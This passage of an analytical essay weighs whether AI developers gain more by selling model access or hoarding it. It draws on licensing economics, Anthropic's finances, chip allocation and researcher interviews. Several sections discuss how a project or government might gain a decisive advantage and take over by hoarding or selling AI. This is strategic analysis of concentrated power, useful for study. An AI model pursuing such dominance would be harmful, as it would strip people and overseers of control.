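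Anthropic comes closer to Christiano's picture of a company that pays for its research by selling. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its sales covered about 97% of its operating costs. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but that is a poor measure of whether customers pay for the research. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

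Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within the next twelve months, the Associated Press reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes over the next twelve months. The full $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet these commitments only if its sales grow a lot or investors make up the difference. A project with no customers probably couldn't make commitments on this scale unless it had a very rich government behind it.

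All this is still small compared with the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is about 0.06% of that, and would have to grow nearly 900-fold to reach half. The 0.06% figure overstates Anthropic's share, because world output counts only the value each firm adds, and Anthropic pays much of its revenue to the companies that supply its computing power.

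Revenue could also make a hoarder look weaker than it is. Diegocaleiro pointed out in a comment on Grace's post that someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses, but built only one for himself, would add nothing to the local economy. Similarly, an AI that spent all its time improving itself might produce a lot of valuable work without selling any of it.

Selling has nevertheless brought companies much closer to the size at which hoarding might work. Christiano thought a 10,000-fold gain was unlikely for a team with a billion dollars. Anthropic's operating costs are now about $70 billion a year, so it would need a gain of a little over 200-fold to do the work of an eighth of today's world economy. That is still an enormous jump, but it is about fifty times smaller. A company could sell AI until it was large and start hoarding later, but it would then lose its revenue just as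 its bills were highest. If Anthropic stopped selling tomorrow, it would need another source of money for almost all of its operating costs.

### Who could afford not to sell

Kokotajlo's first answer to Christiano was that somebody else might fund a project that hoarded its AI. When he wrote in 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Investors might even want a project with astounding technology to hoard it, if they thought a decisive advantage was worth more than the lost sales. He also pointed out that armed forces routinely keep their best technology to themselves.

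One reader doubted that this could continue if AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did. At least 10% of the world's output might then go into AI research and its hardware, and not even Google could pay for its share without earning something in the short term. Ten percent of today's output is about $12 trillion a year.

Kokotajlo largely accepted this. In such a boom, the people rich enough to fund a leading project one year would be far poorer than those who could fund one the next. The hoarder might still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink as its share of the funding fell. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* includes lost sales among the things that could shorten a lead. It also lists things that could lengthen one, and two of these would help a seller more than a hoarder that hides its best AI: a project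 known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily, and a product with more users can provide more data to improve it.

His other answer was that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes. If the tax falls on the AI industry, the project's budget grows as fast as the industry does. In the model, *s* − *h* is then zero, so no seller catches up with a hoarder that starts ahead. The tax would also take money from the sellers' own research.

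For now, an ordinary tax on the whole economy would raise much more than a tax on AI companies. A 10% tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise less than $7 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, while 1% of annual American output is about $300 billion, more than four times Anthropic's revenue. The United States could therefore fund a secret project larger than any AI company's without a boom. But if AI companies kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, they would eventually overtake the project unless the government taxed them more heavily or raised the project's budget.

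Even a well-funded state project would need good researchers, enough chips and tools at least as good as those on sale to succeed. But the government could buy access to the companies' models and keep its own improvements secret. Christiano's concession about major powers, which surprised Kokotajlo, applies to a project like this. Christiano expected such a lead to take less and less time to build if growth accelerated. His argument is therefore mainly about companies and is little reassurance about a government that can pay for AI without selling it.

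### Taking over by selling

Christiano also objected that a project whose technology made it much more productive than everyone else could take over the world by selling products. He argued that until a company makes up a large part of the world economy, the income from sales lets it grow faster than it could by hoarding. A company that wanted power would then have no reason to hide its technology, and a larger share of the market would bring it closer to its goal.

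Kokotajlo didn't believe selling could be enough, however good the products were. He replied that the company would sooner or later attract too much attention, and others would tax it, nationalise it or copy it. These checks can fail, since the East India Company began as a trader and came to rule much of India. But Christiano himself had thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. A government that nationalised the company would control the leading AI and could fund it from taxes, so it could stop selling access.

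## The case that circumstances make the choice

Kokotajlo and Christiano argued about whether selling AI or hoarding it would make a project more powerful. Grace expected that the situation would make one option "obviously better", but that outsiders could not tell in advance which one.

Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have believed they had found a way to improve themselves very quickly, since writing lets people store more than they can remember and build on earlier work. Grace thought the inventor should probably not have hoarded writing to seize power alone. She didn't explain why, but most of the benefit of writing comes from other people using it. One literate person can keep better notes, but to run an army or collect taxes with writing, the inventor needs clerks who can read, and each clerk can teach others. Hoarding would therefore have been a mistake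 even for someone who wanted power.

A technology can speed up thinking and still give its only owner little power. AI may be different, because a project can run thousands of copies of its system and have them read one another's work. The project could then get much of the benefit of wide use without letting anyone else use the system.

Grace's claim is hard to test as it stands, because almost any decision can look obvious afterwards. But economists have long studied the similar problem of whether the owner of an invention should license it to other firms or use it alone. Their work identifies conditions that an outsider could check in advance.

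### What makes an invention hard to sell

Some owners keep an idea because they can't find a way to sell it. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay. Because of this problem, known as Arrow's information paradox, someone with a better way to train AI models must either explain it, and so give it away, or ask buyers to take its value on trust. Even if the owner makes a sale, without legal protection a single buyer can reproduce the information cheaply and destroy the seller's monopoly. So the owner may be able to profit only by using the idea in-house, even if others could make better use of it.

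Selling access to a model avoids most of this difficulty. Customers can try the model on their own work and see what it is worth without getting the weights. The methods behind the model are much harder to sell. Arrow thought it was especially difficult to charge for findings used mainly for further research, and that these might have commercial value only if other firms couldn't use them. A company could therefore sell its model and hoard its research for purely commercial reasons.

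An owner who can sell an invention may also need other people's help to profit from it. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, Teece uses the term "complementary assets" for the other things an inventor needs, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. Some are generic and easy to hire, while others are specialised to the invention.

Teece recommends licensing an invention when it is hard to copy and the other assets it needs are easy to find. If it is easy to copy and depends on specialised assets, the inventor should try to own the most important ones. Otherwise, a partner that has them may learn the technology and become a stronger competitor.

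A developer whose AI designs promising drugs still needs clinical trials, regulatory approval and a sales force, so it would probably do best to work with drug companies. A developer whose AI writes good software needs much less help and could sell the software without a partner. Hoarding becomes more attractive as AI can do more of the remaining work. This is a commercial version of Yudkowsky's argument about supply chains.

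Teece's paper also gives a reason to doubt Grace. Teece thought the decision was hard when an invention was easy to copy and specialised assets were critical, and that such situations were common.

### One rival can reverse the decision

A buyer who competes with the owner pays for the technology but also takes customers and pushes down prices. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) calls the payment the "revenue effect" and the owner's lost profit "rent dissipation". The owner gains from selling a licence if the payment exceeds the lost profit.

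Suppose the price of a product is *P* = 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity on sale. Production costs nothing, only firms with the technology can make the product, and each firm chooses its quantity taking the other firms' quantities as given. A firm that sells *q* earns *q*(1 − *Q*), which is highest when *q* = 1 − *Q*. With *n* firms, each sells 1/(*n* + 1) at a price of 1/(*n* + 1), so each earns 1/(*n* + 1)².

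| Firms with the technology | Price | Profit per firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4, or 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/9, or 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16, or 0.063 | 0.188 |

If the owner is a monopolist, licensing one competitor cuts its profit from 0.250 to 0.111, a loss of 0.139. The competitor would earn only 0.111, so it can't pay enough to cover that loss, and the owner hoards its AI.

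If a rival already has equivalent technology, licensing a third firm cuts the owner's profit from 0.111 to 0.063, a loss of 0.049. The newcomer would earn 0.063, so it can pay a licence fee that covers the loss and leaves the owner up to 0.014 better off, and the owner sells. The rival's presence reverses the owner's decision because the rival loses as much from the new competition as the owner does but gets none of the licence fee.

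The rival can do the same. If each of the two owners licenses one newcomer, there are four firms and each earns 0.040. Each owner then has 0.080, including the fee, compared with 0.111 if neither had sold. But an owner that refused to sell while its rival did would have only 0.063. Both therefore sell, although both would be better off if neither did. When products are identical and licensing costs nothing to arrange, the number of licences has no natural limit, since each owner wants one more firm using its technology than the other has. Arora and Fosfuri note that owners have an incentive to agree to restrict licensing. An agreement among AI companies to hold back their best models might therefore raise their profits, even if they made it for safety reasons.

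The case for selling is fragile when there is only one rival. The owner has to collect at least 78% of the newcomer's profit, and legal costs or hard bargaining could easily take more than the remaining 22%. If five firms already have the technology, the owner needs only 36%. Arora and Fosfuri also find that firms that produce little themselves license more, because they have less profit to lose. Competing with a research laboratory that makes no products can also lead a manufacturer to license more.

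*I never promised you a rose garden* found that companies that licensed valuable technologies had slower growth in market share, and that they tried to compensate by demanding stronger payment terms. But the causation could partly run the other way, because a company that is already losing customers has more reason to license its technology.

### Long leads and narrow leads

Big Technology's July 2026 article *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the article, a company with a long lead should sell access to its models at a high markup. A company with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, might do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that competitors can't match. If several companies are level, they should sell products, because competition will have driven down the price of access.

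The answer in the licensing example changes if the owner's rival has an older version of the technology. Suppose the owner still produces for nothing, but the rival pays *c* per unit. As long as *c* is below 0.5, the owner earns (1 + *c*)²/9 and the rival earns (1 − 2*c*)²/9. With a licence, both would produce for nothing and each would earn 1/9.

If *c* is 0.1, the licence costs the owner 0.023 and is worth 0.040 to the rival, so the owner sells. If *c* is 0.45, it costs the owner 0.123 and is worth only 0.110, so the owner hoards. The owner switches from selling to hoarding at 0.4. This fits a result by the economists Katz and Shapiro, summarised in *Research Joint Ventures (2022)*, that an innovator licenses small innovations but not large ones when firms compete on quantity. On this account, owners tend to sell when their lead is narrow and hoard when it is long.

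The two arguments conflict partly because they are about different customers. Every buyer in the licensing example competes directly with the owner. But a company that doesn't treat patients, lend money or practise law loses little by selling AI to hospitals, banks and law firms. If it has a long lead and few products that compete with its customers' products, it can sell widely without damaging its other business.

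In Arora and Fosfuri's model, buyers pay a fixed sum and can then produce as much as they like, whereas AI companies usually charge for each token. Arrow showed that an inventor can earn as much as a monopolist by charging a suitable royalty to a competitive industry. In the example, a royalty of 1/2 per unit would lead competing firms to charge 1/2 and sell half a unit in total. The owner would collect 1/4, the same as it could earn as a monopolist. AI companies run the models themselves, so they can measure use and charge for it. A long lead therefore doesn't force them to hoard.

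The disagreement about narrow leads is mainly about what a lead can do. Big Technology assumes that even a fairly short one would let a company build products impossible with the previous generation of AI. In the licensing example, that is a large advantage even if it lasts only a few months, so the owner would hoard in that case too. But if the rival's model is nearly as good, customers who can't buy from the leader will buy from the rival. The leader would lose their fees without keeping them out of the market.

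When companies are evenly matched, the answer depends on how they compete. The firms in the licensing example still profit because they limit how much they produce. If their models were identical and they competed on price, selling access would earn them almost nothing, and they would need distinctive products to make money.

Big Technology's account of a long lead fits AI better than a model with fixed fees does. Its case for hoarding with a narrow lead is weaker, because a company would have to build good products for many industries at once, often without the specialised assets Teece describes. Big Technology acknowledges that this strategy would probably destroy companies' revenue from selling access just as they prepare to list their shares. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who rejects the idea and calls the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing".

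### Partial hoarding

A company can sell access to its AI and still give itself an advantage. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that runs its own application and sells AI to competing applications. The provider can give its competitors slower service or fewer features, which is profitable if it earns more from winning over their users than it loses in access fees when competitors leave. Suppose slower service would bring the provider $5 million in extra profit. It would lose money overall if the competitors who left had been paying $8 million in fees, but would come out ahead if they had been paying only $2 million.

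The provider can also reserve its best model for selected partners. Besanson expects this advantage to last longer, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode it. His analysis assumes a single provider, so it applies less to customers who can easily switch. But providers do have a conflict of interest. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe how the main providers now compete with start-ups that pay them for access, and call for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality.

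Some uses of AI are valuable mainly because other people don't have them. In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Abramovitch (2026) gives the example of financial trading, which he estimates earns about $200 billion a year. If a second firm discovers a profitable trading strategy, the two firms together make less than the first made alone. An AI company might therefore use its model to trade for itself instead of selling it to trading firms. The same reasoning applies to an AI that finds weaknesses in enemy computers. It doesn't apply to an AI that translates documents, which is just as useful to one customer when others have it too.

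### Owners with other aims

These calculations determine the choice only for an owner who wants profit and knows what each course would earn. In the example with one rival, selling raises the owner's profit by an eighth at most. An owner who would give up that much to keep the technology in fewer hands will hoard. A monopolist who wants the technology to spread can license one competitor by giving up about a ninth of its profit. An owner's motives can therefore determine the choice when selling and hoarding earn similar profits. They matter less when the difference is large, unless the project has a patient backer.

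A project that wants power may also value things that don't appear in its profits, such as its rivals' weakness. Selling might make everyone richer but leave the project less able to dominate them. Grace's inventor could not have gained much power by hoarding writing, but it doesn't follow that every power-seeking owner would find selling better.

An owner who fears misuse might give defenders early access to its AI instead of releasing it to everyone or hoarding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company with an AI that can find security flaws in software. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working attack. Attackers keep this advantage if the company releases the AI to everyone at once, and both sides are left with the older model if it releases the AI to nobody.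 Early access gives defenders a head start.

In the model, the company weighs the benefit to defenders against the losses from delaying general release, and the best option is to give defenders early access. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI abilities from a panel of language models, so the ideal delay is uncertain. But the choice depends heavily on the owner's aims, since a company that considered only the losses from delay would release its AI to everyone immediately.

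Outsiders may find it hard to tell caution from self-interest. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* points out that restricting access can protect a company's subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. A company may also release a model too freely if the harm from misuse falls on other people.

Owners can also misjudge their position. Suppose the owner in the licensing example doesn't know whether a rival has equivalent technology. Selling gains the owner 0.014 if a rival has it and loses the owner 0.028 if none does, assuming the buyer pays the full value of the licence in either case. The owner should sell only if it thinks the chance that a rival has the technology is at least two-thirds. AI companies often have to guess, because they keep their best models secret from one another.

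Even a company that knows its technology well can misjudge what else it needs. Teece describes how the British company EMI invented the CAT scanner but lacked the training and servicing network that hospitals needed. It lost its lead in the American market within six years. He thinks EMI could probably have got that network by partnering with a company such as Siemens.

### Conditions that favour each course

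Arora and Fosfuri argue that the choice also depends on how distinctive the product is. A new licensee takes business from every firm when they all sell much the same thing, but competes mostly with the owner when the owner's product is distinctive. They found extensive licensing in petrochemicals, where products are similar, and much less in pharmaceuticals.

The type of company matters too. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains, a company that runs its own models earns money by controlling access, while a platform company may gain more if its model becomes the standard. A cloud provider can profit either way.

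| Circumstance | Favours selling | Favours hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | They offer something nearly as good | They can't make a comparable product |
| Customers | They work in markets the owner doesn't serve | They would compete with the owner |
| Payment | The owner can meter use and collect most of the value | Fees are hard to collect or contracts are costly |
| Copying | Customers learn little about how the AI works | Customers could reproduce it |
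| Other assets | Other firms control what the owner needs | The owner has them, or its AI can replace them |
| Product | Firms sell much the same thing | The owner's product is distinctive |
| Source of value | Wide use makes the AI more valuable | The AI is valuable because others lack it |
| Funding | The owner needs revenue soon | Investors or a government will pay |
| Chips | The owner has capacity to spare | Its own research is a better use of them |
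| Aims | The owner wants profit or wide access | The owner wants power or fears misuse |

Governments can override all of this, as when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that limiting access to America's most advanced models could undermine the president's own AI strategy.

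Some conditions can also favor selling while others favor hoarding for the same company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release AI that could do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, some saying it would vary by company.

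Those who expected secrecy most often cited the danger of helping competitors and the shortage of chips. Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting a release. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is a poor guide to what will happen. But it supports the part of Grace's claim about uncertainty, because the researchers saw strong pressures both ways and disagreed about what companies would do. One researcher expected companies to avoid the choice by keeping their strongest model and selling cheaper ones trained with it.

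## What an AI model earns in use and in sale

Anthropic uses its computing power to develop new models, help its own staff, and serve customers, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 podcast interview (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). The same chips can do all three jobs, but not at the same time. Whether a company gains by keeping its AI to itself therefore depends partly on whether an additional chip would earn more in internal use or in serving customers.

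### The value of the next chip

A company should keep giving customers more chip time as long as the next hour would earn more from them than in-house, counting both what they pay and what the company learns from them. The average value of an hour can mislead, because each additional hour is worth less in either use. The keenest customers pay the most, and researchers run their most promising experiments first.

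Suppose customers pay $6 for an hour of chip time, after the other costs of serving them, and the company learns something worth another $1. The first hours it uses in-house are worth $12 each, and the value of each further hour falls steadily, reaching $2 when every chip is in use there. The company should then use half its chips for its own work, because at that point the next hour is worth $7 either way. If a better model doubles the value of every in-house hour, the in-house share rises to 85%. The company should turn away all its customers only if in-house hours become worth at least three and a half times their original value. In practice the threshold would be higher, because the last customers turned away would be the ones willing to pay most.

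What a company learns from customers is hard to price. Rao said that when customers complain about where a model gets stuck, Anthropic makes those problems targets for training, though it doesn't train on business customers' data and uses consumers' data only with their permission. Sometimes a middleman learns from the users instead. Abramovitch points out that Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, records which changes programmers prefer and trains its own models on those preferences. If customers compete with the developer, the price also has to cover the profit the developer loses to them, as in the licensing example.

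This trade-off matters mainly because chips are scarce. If a company could rent any number at a fixed price, it would rent more for research whenever that was worthwhile, and serving customers would take none away from researchers. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand in April, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI this year. Renting extra chips at short notice is expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of short-term contracts led to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

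Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an analysis from April 2026, explains why the shortage matters more than the running costs. Electricity costs little compared with the chips themselves, so anyone who has AI chips will keep them busy and only has to decide what to use them for. Microsoft, for example, disappointed investors with the growth of Azure, its cloud service, although it had plenty of willing customers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company first supplied its own AI products, then its researchers, and gave Azure what was left. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the graphics chips that came online over two quarters.

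Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's own products had higher margins and brought in more over a customer's lifetime. Outsiders could still buy those products, so Microsoft was hoarding chips more than it was hoarding AI. In Stratechery's view, the shortage also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to limit the release of its Mythos model that month, besides its stated security concern. Subscribers on flat monthly plans would have been especially costly to serve, because they could use far more chip time without paying more.

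### How companies divide their chips

In 2025, Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources AI companies use. Epoch AI relies on press reports that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion from customers that year, less than the $6.8 billion it spent on cloud computing alone.

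Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure and taking in $17 billion. How much of that spending went to research and how much to serving customers can only be estimated. One way is to use the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of serving customers. A reader of Abramovitch's essay cites an industry estimate of "over 70%" for Anthropic. At 70%, and if all of those costs are for computing, serving customers would use about $5.1 billion, or about half the computing bill.

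The share of computing that goes to customers depends heavily on the margin assumed. Epoch AI uses a range of 40 to 80% in its work on Anthropic's 2025 finances. At 80%, customers would account for about a third of the computing bill in the latest quarter. At 40%, they would account for all of it, which can't be right because Anthropic also trains its own models. If customers account for about half, they now get a larger share of Anthropic's chips than they did in 2025. But research and staff would still have received about $5 billion of computing in one quarter, compared with less than $6.8 billion in all of 2025. On that estimate, research has grown along with sales, as Christiano's argument would predict.

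These shares don't show what one more chip is worth, but Rao's comments give some idea. He said Anthropic won't let the computing power for model development fall below a certain level, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. He also said the chips its employees use could instead bring in "billions of dollars of revenue". Anthropic's annual revenue rate had recently passed $30 billion, so even $3 billion would have been close to a tenth of it.

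When the interviewer asked what Anthropic would do if its computing power suddenly doubled or grew tenfold, Rao thought it would probably divide the new chips in much the same way as the old ones. A company would do this if an extra chip were worth about as much in each use. Rao had good reason to make the arrangement sound sensible to investors, but his answer doesn't fit a company that wants to stop selling or one that sees research as a luxury.

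SpaceX has gone further towards selling. It develops its own AI models, yet Epoch AI reports that it rents some of its AI computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. It seems to expect to earn more by renting those chips to competitors than by using them for its own models.

### Letting AI do the research

The main reason to keep a model in-house is to have it help build the next one. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were true of all the company's computing power, a customer would have to pay ten times what the computing costs to match its value in research.

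It can't be true of every chip, because a company that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left for their experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research computing at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest presumably goes on experiments and other development work. Eleven of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named computing power as a possible limit on automated research.

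Research is also worth more to a company with more chips. A discovery that cuts computing costs by 1% would save Anthropic nearly $100 million a quarter at its current spending. The same discovery would save a hoarder with a tenth as many chips a tenth as much. So although customers compete with researchers for chips, a company with many customers has more to gain from a discovery.

Rao said Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, writes more than 90% of the company's code. This shows that the company finds the tool useful, but not how much it speeds up research, since programmers may have been waiting for experiments to finish anyway. He also said the models don't yet do research entirely by themselves, and that Anthropic still needs talented people to set its direction.

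Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce many.

An AI that runs experiments well but chooses them badly could use a lot of chips for little gain. In-house research might then be worth less than the amount of code the AI writes suggests. One participant, who worked at a nonprofit, thought the most useful step would be to measure directly how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies.

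An estimate of what in-house research is worth could also soon be badly out of date. A researcher at a leading AI company, citing figures from the testing group METR, told Field and colleagues that the length of tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every four months since 2024. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

Anthropic is betting that AI will get much better at research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company with that plan might reasonably give its researchers chips that would earn more today if they were used to serve customers.

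### Trading on what others don't know

A company that uses its model for AI research gives up sales because it needs the chips, while one that uses its model for financial trading may give them up because the model is worth more when nobody else has it.

Suppose an AI correctly predicts from a company's results that a share selling for $100 will soon be worth $101. Every 1,000 shares that traders buy raise the price by one cent, and for simplicity, everyone pays the final price. A lone trader does best by buying 50,000 shares at $100.50, for a profit of $25,000. If two traders have the same AI, each buys about 33,000 shares, the price rises to about $100.67, and each makes about $11,000. Together they make about $22,000, less than the $25,000 one trader makes alone. Ten traders would make about $8,300 in total. The rest goes to the people who sold them the shares, who get a higher price.

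Abramovitch makes the stronger claim that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Two firms together would then make half as much as one alone. The fall is smaller in this example, though it could be larger if the two raced to trade first. In either case, the second trader can't pay enough for the AI to cover the owner's loss, so the owner earns more by trading alone.

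But a general-purpose model can do more than trade. To protect its trading advantage, a developer would have to withhold the model from everyone or find a reliable way to stop customers from using it to trade. If it withheld the model, it would also lose the programmers, law firms and hospitals that wanted it for other things. Abramovitch writes that some trading firms make as much as $50 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's sales at their current rate. Anthropic would have to earn more from trading than the most successful of these firms just to replace that revenue, and its advantage would last only until its rivals' models caught up.

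Trading could matter more to a small project that wants to hoard its AI. Christiano's main objection to hoarding was that the hoarder would run out of money, and trading could supply it without giving any outsider access to the model. One percent of the trading industry's $200 billion a year would be $2 billion. Abramovitch repeats a rumour that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that plans to sell nothing before its final product, is already trading with its own models. When a reader asked for his source, he pointed to a social media post and said he had heard the rumour many times. This is weak evidence, but trading would suit such a company.

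### Landlords and shopkeepers

A developer can also use its AI to make drugs, software or other products and sell those. Abramovitch expects more of this as investors start to demand profits, because cheap competitors copy AI models too quickly for selling access to stay profitable. He mentions Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. Most people assume instead that the need for money pushes companies to sell access.

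One reader asked why, in that case, shopping centre owners let their units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Railway stations also rent space to coffee shops. The tenants know their trades, and the landlord can collect rent from all of them without learning how to sell clothes or make coffee. A researcher at a leading AI company made the same point to Field and colleagues, saying that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI.

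The reader conceded that the comparison would fail if the businesses renting AI had no advantage that the AI companies couldn't copy. That is closer to true for software than for drugs, because AI companies employ many programmers and use their own coding tools every day. Another reader pointed out that AI companies' managers have never run a pharmaceutical laboratory. A shortage of chips probably also matters less for drugs than for software, since much of the cost of developing a drug is in clinical trials, which need patients and time.

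Rao said that Anthropic mainly builds a platform for other companies' products, but makes its own when it can see where the models are heading. For example, it released Claude Code before the models could do everything the product was designed for. When the interviewer said that some customers were scared of Anthropic as a competitor, Rao replied that it tries to work with them as partners. Stratechery expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to compete more directly with software companies, and notes that this would be consistent with not selling their best models.

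### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. When asked about the release of AI that could do AI research, only 10 expected companies to keep it internal.

The study also counted how many of the interviews contained each reason.

| Reasons to keep the AI internal | Interviews | Reasons to expect a release | Interviews |
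|---|---|---|---|
| A release would help competitors | 12 | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| The technology might spread or be misused | 6 | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| | | Customers can find uses that the developer can't | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, and the counts don't measure how much weight anyone put on each reason. A start-up founder who expected a release said that "holding a model back is expensive" and that the companies had to keep showing investors rising revenue. The founder thought researchers overrated the chance of secrecy because they worried mainly about superintelligence.

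The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Only seven worked at leading AI companies at the time, and four others used to work at one. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to sort the interviews by position, giving it one anonymised transcript at a time, and the first author alone devised and applied the categories for the reasons. Nobody measured whether a second person would have categorised the reasons the same way, so the difference between 12 mentions and 10 means very little.

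Since the interviews in 2025, companies have sold some systems of the kind the researchers had in mind and kept others. Anthropic sells the tool that writes most of its own code but has stronger models it hasn't released. The six people who gave qualified answers may have been the most accurate.

### Selling the smaller model

A developer can keep its best model to itself and sell a smaller one trained on the large model's answers to many questions. This is called distillation, and Anthropic says that leading companies routinely use it to make cheaper models for their customers. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues to expect developers to keep the large model and sell a distilled one. The student thought the large model would be uneconomical to serve and that competitors could copy it from its answers.

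Selling the small model can save a lot of chip time. Suppose it needs a tenth of the chip time for each answer and customers pay half as much for it. An hour of chip time then brings in five times as much money. The company can serve the same number of requests with a tenth of the chips and use the rest to run the large model for its own research. Its revenue falls by half, but a project that hoarded completely would lose all of it. A company can therefore sell one model and hoard another, which is a serious problem for the argument that sellers outgrow hoarders.

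How much revenue the company loses depends on what its rivals sell. Rao said the returns to having the best model are extremely high for business customers. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $30 billion by the end of March, which he credited to better models and the products built around them. A company that offered only a weaker model while a competitor sold its best could lose customers quickly.

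The risk is smaller if competitors are also short of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones. It also predicts that efficiency will improve so fast that the small models will soon match today's best. Customers might then see their models improve every few months without knowing how far ahead the unreleased ones were.

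### How to find out

A company could measure what an extra chip is worth to its research by giving some randomly chosen teams 10% more computing power for several months and seeing how much more they discovered. It could value each discovery by the chips it saved or the revenue it added, then compare the total with what customers would have paid for the same computing power. The experiment would need many teams, because one lucky discovery could be worth more than all the others combined. Anthropic's teams already have to explain what they would do with more computing power and what return they expect, so the company probably has rough estimates of this value.

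Outsiders could learn a lot from much less information. Companies could report each quarter how many chip hours went to customers, research and staff, and their net revenue per hour sold. If a company kept moving chips to research while customers offered rising prices for them, it must have valued its own use more highly. If it was renting expensive extra chips to serve customers, selling was still worth the rent. Rao said in May that Anthropic's deal to use SpaceX's data centre in Memphis would especially help it serve individual subscribers.

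## How quickly a technical lead leaks

A company that sells access to its AI gives up chips and may also lose its lead. Worry about losing the lead was behind the most common reason for secrecy that Field and colleagues heard. Christiano thought the protection secrecy gives against spying usually doesn't make up for the lost trade. Hoarding can stop only some of the leaks, because knowledge also gets from a leading project to its rivals in ways that don't involve customers.

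### What hoarding closes

Customers can save a model's answers and train another model on them. They can also use the model to help build a rival AI, for instance by having it write training code. Employees take what they know to their next job, researchers publish their findings, and hackers or disloyal insiders steal files.

| Channel | What rivals get | If the project stops selling |
|---|---|---|
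| Customers copy the model's answers | Examples to train on | Closes, unless someone gets in without permission |
| Customers use the model to build a rival | Cheap research work | Closes, with the same exception |
| Staff change jobs | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Stays open |
| Researchers publish | Methods, often in detail | Stays open until the project also stops publishing |
| Thieves take files | Weights, code or plans | Stays open, with fewer ways in |

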